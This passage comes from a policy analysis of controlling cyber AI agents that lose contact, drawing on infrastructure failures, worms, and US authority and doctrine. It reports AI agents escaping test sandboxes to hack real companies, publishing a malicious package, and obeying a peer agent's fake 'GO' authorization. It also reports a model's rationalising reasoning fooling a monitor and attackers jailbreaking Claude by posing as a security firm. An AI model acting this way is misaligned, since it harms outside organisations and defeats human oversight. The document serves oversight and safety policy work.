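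Each grid operator must have a written plan for continuing its work if it loses its main control centre. The plan gives the backup's location and describes its tools, data links, voice communications, power supply and security. It also states who has the authority to decide when to use the backup. The backup must be fully working within two hours, and the plan must state whom to notify in the meantime, how to manage the risk to the grid and what each staff member does.

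The main and backup systems must not depend on each other, and each site must keep a copy of the plan. Every year, the operator must time a simulated changeover, run the backup for at least two continuous hours, and review the plan. It must also update the plan within 60 days of any change to what it covers. The standard doesn't require a second backup, so an operator that has already lost one site may have no fallback if the other fails.

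These plans take effect when someone decides that the control centre is no longer working. On 14 August 2003, staff at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, didn't know that theirs had partly failed. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated found that the control room's alarm software stalled at 14:14. No warning appeared, and the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

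The server running the alarm software failed at 14:41. A backup server took over, inherited the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. The system automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted the servers but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut off. People outside the company phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators trusted their screens, which showed nothing unusual. They realised only at about 15:42 that their system was faulty. Shortly after 16:05, another major line shut off and the failure spread across the region within minutes. About 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power.

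The collapse came roughly two hours after the alarms stalled, which is as long as the standard now allows for a move to the backup centre. The backup server didn't help because it was running the same stalled program.

For almost half an hour, the first server was running but its alarm function was not working. A heartbeat sent by the server would have looked normal during that time. To be useful, a heartbeat has to come from the function that people rely on. A test alarm that an operator must see and acknowledge would have exposed the fault.

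### Independent safety systems and Deepwater Horizon

Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, add a separate safety instrumented system so that stopping a disaster doesn't depend on the people or computers running the plant. The system consists of sensors, a simple logic unit, and valves or switches that shut part of the plant down. The international standard for these systems is IEC 61511.

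Engineers start by listing the hazards and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. They then decide how much of the risk each layer of protection must remove. For every safety function, they write a specification that includes the limit that triggers it, how fast it must respond and the safe state it brings the process to.

They also give each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A level 1 function may fail 1% to 10% of the times the plant needs it, and each higher level cuts that rate by a factor of ten. After installation, staff have to test the function at fixed intervals, because equipment that sits idle for years can break without anyone noticing.

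For example, an ordinary control system might keep a tank at 10 bar. If the pressure reaches 15 bar, the safety system detects this with its own sensor and closes the feed valve, regardless of the control system's commands. Under the standard, a fault in the control system must not disable the safety system. Operators should normally also have a manual way to trigger the shutdown, such as a button, that doesn't go through the logic unit.

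A safety system of this kind works without contact with anyone. The equivalent for a cyber agent would be a small, separate program that cuts off the agent's access if the agent breaks a limit. Failure rates are harder to estimate for a cyber agent. Engineers can estimate how often a tank will overheat, but an enemy chooses the situations the agent faces and will look for ones its designers forgot.

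The Deepwater Horizon blowout on 20 April 2010 shows that an emergency system designed to work without contact can still fail. The drilling rig's blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed, had an automatic "deadman" function. If the preventer lost electrical power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig all at once, the deadman was supposed to close a pair of bladed rams to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Either of two identical control pods could trigger it.

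Explosions on the rig killed 11 people and cut those connections. The US Chemical Safety Board found in its 2014 analysis of the preventer that both pods had faults. A wiring error in one had drained a battery it needed. The other had a different wiring error that should also have disabled it, but a second failed battery happened to cancel out the effect. The Board concluded that the deadman probably closed the rams that night. But by then, pressure in the well had buckled the drill pipe and pushed part of it outside the blades, so the rams couldn't cut it cleanly and the well stayed open.

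Earlier investigators disagreed about the timing, and some thought the rams closed only two days later, when a remotely operated submersible triggered them. Either way, the well wasn't sealed, and oil flowed for 87 days.

Requiring three simultaneous losses protects against false alarms, which matter when the response is to cut through a working well. But it also meant the deadman couldn't act until the explosions had cut all three connections, and according to the Board, the pipe had buckled before then. A cyber agent whose emergency stop waits for total loss of contact could have the same problem, because the worst damage might happen while some messages are still getting through.

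The second pod shows that having a backup installed does not guarantee redundancy. An inspector would have counted two pods, but one was dead and the other worked only by luck.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. They used the companies' control systems to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations, and some operators watched the cursor move across their screens without being able to stop it. The intruders also damaged equipment that connected the control centres to the substations, so the operators couldn't close the breakers remotely.

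The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. Repairing the control systems took much longer, and the companies were still running parts of their networks manually months later.

The operators' trouble began while the link was still working, because someone else was using it. Losing the link is an improvement in that situation. The companies could then switch to manual control because they still had breakers that a person could close and crews who knew the substations.

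Western governments now ask infrastructure operators to prepare for something similar. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says that in a conflict, operators should expect unreliable outside connections and intruders with some access to their control networks, in advice quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The agency also wants operators to practice switching to manual operation in case isolating their systems doesn't work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

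In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners published a guide to deliberately isolating vital systems. In its example, a fictional electricity company disconnects in five steps. The company first blocks access for staff working from home, then remote access from its own offices. Next, it cuts the links between its business and control networks, then the less important links to other companies' control networks. Finally, it isolates its vital systems completely.

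The company defines the trigger for each step beforehand. The Directorate also wants operators to keep a paper copy of the plan and test isolating all their vital systems together, because a test of one system may not reveal what the others depend on. During isolation, they should keep checking that nobody has reconnected the networks by accident.

The guide lists shared services whose loss can bring down an isolated system, including identity checks and clock synchronization. An AI agent may rely on both. An authority lease is useless if the agent's clock is unreliable. Armed forces that expect to isolate a base's network in a crisis would also have to test the agent with the network isolated.

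### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries gave voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

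The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property. They think large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for these systems, because such models can invent plausible falsehoods. They would also limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved, and warn that a problem may escalate before operators notice it.

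They ask operators to make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant stops using the AI. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. When buying equipment, operators should ask whether it can run on site without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor.

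The agencies also worry that staff who depend on AI will forget how to run the plant without it. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. In Ukraine, a company whose crews had lost these skills would have taken longer to restore power.

CISA and its partners mostly consider what happens when the AI fails. They give less attention to a working AI whose supervisors can't be reached, probably because a plant's operators are usually in the building. On a remote base with no trained operator awake, nobody can follow an instruction to "revert to manual control."

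In May 2026, six agencies from five of those countries published broader advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers AI agents in general and refers readers to the December guidance for operational technology. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer the matter to a human when uncertain, and that they keep working partially when some functions fail. Operators should be able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. The agencies also recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges and that any authority they delegate have an expiry time.

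Some of the agencies' guidance is hard to apply without a link. They want a central system to check permission for each action an agent takes, and they warn that intruders can exploit an agent that relies on stored approvals. An agent that has lost contact can't reach the central system, so it must either do nothing or use stored approvals. Bounded delegation is a stored approval, so it carries this risk. The risk doesn't rule it out, but the stored limits have to be narrow, hard to alter and set to expire.

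The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they want human approval wherever errors would have serious consequences, such as before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, and they put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. In separate advice on cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends starting with low-risk uses and keeping human approval for high-impact actions. Much of what a commander might want from an agent in wartime falls outside these recommendations.

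### What carries over to cyber agents

Electricity grids already offer a rough model for dividing authority between AI systems and humans. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI defence system that detects malicious commands at a substation. Under present practice, according to the paper, the system could isolate part of the computer network within milliseconds, but it would need human authorisation to operate the physical switches or change the settings of the relays that protect the equipment.

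This is a sensible boundary, because a mistake on the computer network is usually easier to undo than damage to a transformer. The boundary is not clean, though, because an agent that isolates a substation's network may also cut off the control room's view of the substation, leaving the operators as blind as FirstEnergy's were. Yazdinejad and colleagues note that isolating a network segment can disrupt neighbouring systems before anyone has been told.

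Several civilian practices would work for cyber agents with little change. A commander can attach instructions to each order for what the agent should do if it hears nothing further, as air traffic controllers do. Naming a decision-maker, as the grid standard does, would settle who declares an agent out of contact, since the agent and headquarters might otherwise disagree about whether contact has been lost. A timed annual test like the one in that standard would show how long people need to take over. The Ukrainian companies' crews are a good argument for keeping someone on the base who can run the network without the agent.

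Planners can apply fail-safe design to an agent only where they can name a safe state. An agent that adjusts filters on its own side's network, for example, could return to the last settings that people had checked, provided the intruder hasn't altered the stored copy. In the opening example, however, neither isolating the base's scheduling server nor leaving it connected is clearly safe.

Lost contact is even harder to plan for when an agent is operating in someone else's network. An agent that stops halfway through a response action may leave the foreign system damaged or leave its own access open for someone else to find. Withdrawing takes further actions, any of which can go wrong while nobody is watching. Unlike a tank in a process plant, whose purpose stays the same, the system may also change while contact is lost. Its owner may be repairing it or moving a hospital's records onto it,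 so a state that was safe when the link failed might not be safe an hour later.

A pilot in cloud has no safe state within reach either, so the aviation rule gives the pilot a route to one. Before an operation starts, planners could do the same for an agent by working out a short series of steps to an acceptable state from each point where the link might fail. If they can't find one, the agent should begin that operation only while a person can reach the agent, and the operation should be short enough to finish before the link is likely to fail.

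## What happened when cyber tools ran beyond their operators' control

Cyber tools ran beyond their makers' control long before anyone connected a language model to one. In each case, it helps to know what limits the makers set before launch, whether they could see what the tool was doing, whether they could stop it, and whom it harmed.

### Self-spreading programs

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) onto the early internet. Morris wanted to expose weak security without attracting attention, according to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991. He meant the worm to skip most computers that already had a copy. But administrators could have blocked it by making clean computers look infected, so he had it install itself one time in seven even when a computer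 appeared to have a copy. This was far too often, and copies piled up on the same computers until many slowed to a halt or crashed.

Morris had not built a way to recall the worm. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network, and the court found that the message got through too late as a result. Universities and military sites were among the victims. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1989 that the worm might have infected as many as 6,000 computers, and gave cost estimates from $100,000 to $10 million. Nobody made a proper count, and the figure of 6,000 seems to have begun as a guess that the worm had reached a tenth of the computers then online.

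Stuxnet's makers designed it to work without orders from them. The program sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. The computers that ran the centrifuges had no internet connection, so the makers couldn't count on sending orders. In their 2011 dossier, Nicolas Falliere and colleagues at the security company Symantec found that the program carried all its sabotage instructions with it and had several built-in limits. The sabotage ran only on a specific arrangement of industrial equipment, each infected USB stick was supposed to infect no more than three computers, and copies would stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

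Stuxnet's target check worked well, but its limits on spread did not. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Owners elsewhere had to clean their computers, but nobody has reported comparable damage outside Iran. Stuxnet's expiry date didn't help much, because an antivirus company in Belarus found it two years before that date.

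Copies that reached the internet reported to servers the makers controlled and could receive updates. The makers therefore had only a partial view of the spread, and they could see least on the isolated computers at Natanz, where it mattered most. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2012 that after the program escaped, President Barack Obama asked whether to shut the operation down. He let it continue because it was still doing damage and nobody knew how much Iran had learned. It is not publicly known whether a recall would have reached the isolated copies.

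WannaCry, which the American and British governments blame on North Korea, began encrypting computers and demanding ransom on 12 May 2017. Within days, Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that it had hit more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries. The National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals and other services in England. The health service estimated that it had to cancel more than 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million. The audit office found no sign that the attackers had singled out the health service.

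A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of WannaCry's spread the same day by registering a web address he had found in the program. WannaCry tried to contact that address before doing anything else, and shut down if it got an answer. Its developers may have added this check to hide from analysts rather than as a way to stop the program.

The switch also had a gap, because WannaCry kept running by default if it got no answer from the address. Computers that couldn't reach the internet, or whose networks blocked the address, stayed at risk, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to ask organisations not to block it. Anyone who bought the address could also activate the switch. That was lucky in 2017, but a military operator could not accept a stop switch that any stranger could use.

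NotPetya appeared six weeks later, on 27 June 2017. The American and British governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence. Its operators planted it in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many companies used to file Ukrainian taxes. Starting with that update was the only real limit on who would be harmed, because NotPetya spread automatically once inside a network and did not check which country it was in. It was disguised as ransomware, but victims who paid had no way to get their data back.

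NotPetya could disable a multinational's computers worldwide through a single office in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs and put its loss at $250 million to $300 million. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the drug company Merck had lost $870 million, and that a White House assessment put total damage above $10 billion. NotPetya even hit companies in Russia. Researchers found a way to protect computers, but someone had to apply it to each one separately. There is no evidence that the operators had a working way to recall NotPetya, though they may not have wanted one. For commanders who do want one, NotPetya shows that they can't rely on a tool staying where they release it.

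### A spying campaign with few human decisions

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, noticed that someone was using its coding agent to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

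Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and then stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, so the operators could not have followed individual actions. They relied on Claude's summaries, which sometimes included invented credentials or presented public information as secrets it had extracted. When a person makes only about five decisions in an operation, much depends on the accuracy of the report behind each one.

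As far as anyone knows, the operators never lost control of Claude, but Anthropic's limits on it failed. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, and the group got around this by posing as a security firm running defensive tests and breaking the job into pieces that looked innocent. Anthropic could stop the campaign because it owned the model, and it banned accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation. Armed forces that rent a model depend on its provider in the same way.

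### Tests that reached real organisations

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. They often use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The exercise runs in a sandbox, an environment that should be sealed off, and the developers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In 2026 several companies found that their models had been breaking into real organisations.

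Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in an alignment assessment published in September. In all four, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company, was misconfigured. None of the instructions listed which computers Claude was allowed to attack.

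The earliest incident was in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its practice target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried the command seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it searched elsewhere, took administrator control of an outsider's computer and read someone's personal information. The run ended when the model had used up its budget.

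Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but it couldn't find the flag and came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the real company in four runs. In the run Anthropic examined most closely, it downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account, and it kept going until the company's system stopped responding.

An internal research model lost its practice target when a 24-hour timer shut the computer down. It searched for the target on the internet and broke into a real company's system. Later it recognised that the company was real, and stopped.

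In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Mythos 5 was preparing another when its session timed out.

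These runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and no person intervened. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew that the internet was open. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident, and found three of the four cases the next day. The two victims it could initially reach hadn't noticed anything. That search missed the January case, which Anthropic found only in August. A time limit and a spending limit ended two of the incidents, which supports using limits that work without anyone watching, though both took effect only after the harm had occurred.

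Other developers that used Irregular had similar trouble. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reported for CNN that Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw at another company after the same kind of misconfiguration. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model attacked a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told the Wall Street Journal the model stopped each time once it identified the services as real, and that the cases had not seemed to need public disclosure.

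The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave agents internet access in a late-July test. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI*. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

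### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's own incident was much larger, and its staff had several chances to stop it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The intruders were OpenAI's agents, mostly running on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had meant each agent to solve hacking exercises alone and offline.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that found unknown flaws in a service inside the sandbox, reached the internet and left each other messages on an improvised board. They were looking for answers to a set of 898 exercises. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of these, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the board. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.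 They also entered OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the exercises and the message board. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the compromised service, the company took the service offline and resumed testing two days later. The people leading the July response had not understood what the old message board was for, and by 8 July the agents had a new one.

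OpenAI began stopping the exercises only after another alert on 19 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Stopping every copy took ten days, even though they ran in the company's own data centres, with working links and no enemy interfering. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

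OpenAI had an override throughout June and early July. The responders on 27 June had enough authority and information to end the run, but judged that it wasn't serious. A commander could make the same mistake even with a perfect link to the agent. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it wasn't running that kind of monitoring on these tests.

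None of these cases was a documented military AI operation that lost its link. In the tests, the link worked, but either nobody was using it or people used it and misjudged what they saw. No enemy was jamming signals or feeding the agents false orders. The agents were told to hack something and ran without the safeguards of released models, so they were probably more dangerous than an agent that only defends its own network. The cases also can't give a failure rate for military use. Anthropic found four incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts, but in most of those transcripts Claude had no open route to the internet and no reason to look for one. The companies did most of the investigating, though the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the OpenAI models' behaviour independently, and Anthropic has given METR access to do the same.

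### Three ways that limits failed

In some of these cases, the operators set wrong or incomplete limits. Morris chose a bad number for his worm. Opus 4.7's exercise had a fictional target, but nobody had told the model to leave everything else alone. In its written reasoning, the model described a company with the same name as the target as real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the model could reach it.

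Anthropic tested this explanation by rerunning the model from points in the record with small changes. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns without changes. Evidence that the company was a real, long-established business made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and the remaining activity was mostly harmless browsing. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. These results suggest that a clear list of permitted targets would have prevented the attack, and that an agent may treat a target as permitted when nothing says otherwise.

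In other cases, the limits would have been adequate if the agent had been right about its surroundings. An instruction to attack whatever is in a simulation is harmless if the simulation is sealed. The spies of 2025 deliberately exploited this reliance on context by describing work to Claude that would have been acceptable if a real security firm had been doing it. A military agent could be wrong about its surroundings without anyone lying to it, because its information goes out of date once the link fails.

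The research model that lost its target spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, and wrongly decided that it was a replica. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the model eventually stopped on its own. But when Anthropic reran the model in September from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. Google's assurance that Gemini stopped itself three times deserves some caution for the same reason. Anthropic had much better results when it offered the research model a permitted way to abandon a broken task. The model took that option every time, within four turns of losing its target.

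The agents at OpenAI had correct limits and disregarded them. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on, though no human had authorised anything. Some other agents read the same board, judged the activity unethical and refused to join. A fixed program like Stuxnet can spread further than its makers intended, but it can't reason its way around a rule as the first agent did.

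Mythos 5 is harder to classify. In July, Anthropic thought that the model had sincerely mistaken the internet for a simulation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September, the company had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit possible harm, but no less likely to continue. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

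Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reviews records after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anyone who reviews a cut-off agent's log once the link returns should therefore examine the agent's actions before reading its justification for them.

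Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since then. Later models do better in Anthropic's tests, though not perfectly. An agent that loses its link may take thousands of turns after its last message from headquarters, so a limit given only as an instruction could be weakest when nobody can repeat it.

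## Establishing who may authorise an AI agent to act

During the 2026 tests, AI models broke into real companies without anyone having decided that they should. In a military operation, someone with lawful authority has to make that decision. That official has to know where the authority comes from, which rules govern the agent, which reviews must come first and whom to notify. Published policy covers most of this for an American missile or drone, but much less of it for a cyber agent, because the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities.

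### Where American cyber authority comes from

The commander of the remote base cannot rely on the standing order for internal defence to have the agent disable the foreign server that sends instructions to the intruder. The power to order such a response action starts with the president.

Until 2018, a directive from President Barack Obama required the president's approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences. President Donald Trump replaced it that year with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text is classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said publicly in 2020 that NSPM-13 allows the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive operations in cyberspace. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum in 2022 and, according to press reports, kept most of the delegation.

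Because the text is secret, outsiders can't tell whether an official with this authority may approve a class of future actions by an agent or only one operation at a time. An agent that might lose contact needs approval for a class of actions, since nobody can foresee which one will be needed.

In a 2018 statute, Congress also authorised the president to direct US Cyber Command to take proportionate action in foreign networks against an active campaign of cyber attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Section 394 of Title 10 of the US Code classes clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, so they do not require the formal presidential finding that a covert action does.

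Sections 395 and 396 require the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours of conducting a sensitive military cyber operation or using a cyber capability as a weapon. The Secretary must also report every quarter on the legal reviews of such capabilities. Broadly, an operation is sensitive if it targets a country or terrorist group that US forces aren't openly fighting and carries at least a medium risk of consequences such as collateral damage, retaliation or unwanted detection.

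Officials can meet either deadline only if they know what happened. If an agent disables a foreign server on Monday and the agent's link to headquarters returns on Friday, the deadline will pass before anyone there knows it has started. An official could avoid this by limiting an agent that loses contact to actions that need no notice. Telling the committees beforehand what the agent may do while out of contact would also help, though the statute doesn't require it.

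### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The version that took effect in January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

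Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander exercises judgment in deciding to launch a weapon at a certain place and time, even if nobody can steer it afterwards, so the phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot or keep a link open. It has no formal definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, recounts that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

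A weapon must also finish its engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. If it also has no link to an operator, it must end the engagement. Losing contact does not trigger this rule by itself, so an autonomous weapon that is cut off while still inside its intended time and area may carry on.

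The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles could, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A drone sent to strike one radar could still strike it after the link failed, but could not select and attack another.

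That sentence is gone from the policy section of the 2023 text. Dropping it did not necessarily loosen the rule. A semi-autonomous weapon designed to choose its own targets when its link failed would be able to operate as an autonomous weapon, so it would normally need the senior review that applies to those. The 2023 text also lists jamming and communications degradation among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. Still, an official now has to work out from definitions the rule on lost contact that the earlier text stated plainly.

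In the senior review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before units receive it. They check, among other things, that it has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that trained operators have clear procedures for switching its functions off. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review.

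Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend a base against a sudden barrage and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress addressed such waivers in its defence act for fiscal 2026, in a section titled *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

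None of this applies to the agent on the base. The directive's 2012 version excluded autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", the 2023 version excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and neither gives a reason. Oddly, the directive therefore covers an autonomous weapon that blinds a radar with radio energy but not a program that blinds the same radar by corrupting its software.

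It is also hard to know how well the reviews work for the weapons they do cover, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. NSPM-11 is almost eight years newer than NSPM-13 despite its lower number, because the numbering restarted in his second term. NSPM-11 gives the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that.

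The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no updated directive appears to have become public. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), published on 16 September, still cited the 2023 text. The department may have issued a new version without releasing it, since the president didn't order publication and a classified annex to the memorandum was due on the same day. The president also didn't tell the Secretary to include cyber capabilities, so on the public record they remain excluded from the directive.

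Gallego (2026), a US senator from Arizona, had already questioned in June whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. One risk was that a foreign enemy might manipulate systems the military had fielded too hastily in order to cause incidents.

The president also ordered a separate policy, due on the same date, for governing AI in national security systems. Military networks generally count as such systems, so that policy may eventually govern cyber agents instead. NSPM-11 also rescinds President Joe Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance, leaving a gap for the new policy to fill.

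Under NSPM-11, any AI that the national security agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed". An agent that has lost its communications link fails this test while nobody can monitor or correct it. Taken literally, the requirement would bar agencies from using agents wherever contact might fail, which can't be the intent of a memorandum about speeding up AI.

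It makes more sense either to ask for some working route to the agent, such as a trained person on the base, or to let control lapse only for a period the authorising official has accepted. The definition doesn't specify which option applies, so the official should put the choice in writing.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass. An AI agent isn't an individual in the ordinary sense, so it can't be part of the chain. Under this definition, a message like the "GO" that one OpenAI agent posted for the others carries no authority. Likewise, if a planning agent on the base hands tasks to three helpers, the helpers' authority has to come from the officer who approved the planning agent, and can't exceed what that officer approved.

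NSPM-11 also requires the agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The order followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon, but would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said today's frontier models weren't reliable enough for such weapons.

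The bar on suppliers helps military planning, because a force can't rely on a tool that its supplier may withdraw in the middle of a battle. But Anthropic ended the spying campaign of 2025 by banning the attackers' accounts, and a supplier under this bar couldn't do the same to a military agent that had gone wrong. The government's own people would have to stop it, so it matters more which of them holds the stop control.

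A contract can't guarantee much while the model runs in the supplier's data centre, because the supplier can switch it off. If the agencies take the bar seriously, they will have to run models on machines they control. If those machines were on site, an agent on a remote base could also keep its model when the outside link failed.

### Targeting doctrine

An official who authorises an offensive operation also needs a lawful target, and American forces choose cyber targets through the same joint targeting process they use for bombs. The Pentagon revised its doctrine for that process in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the new text, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

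The doctrine says that a human currently initiates actions. It envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

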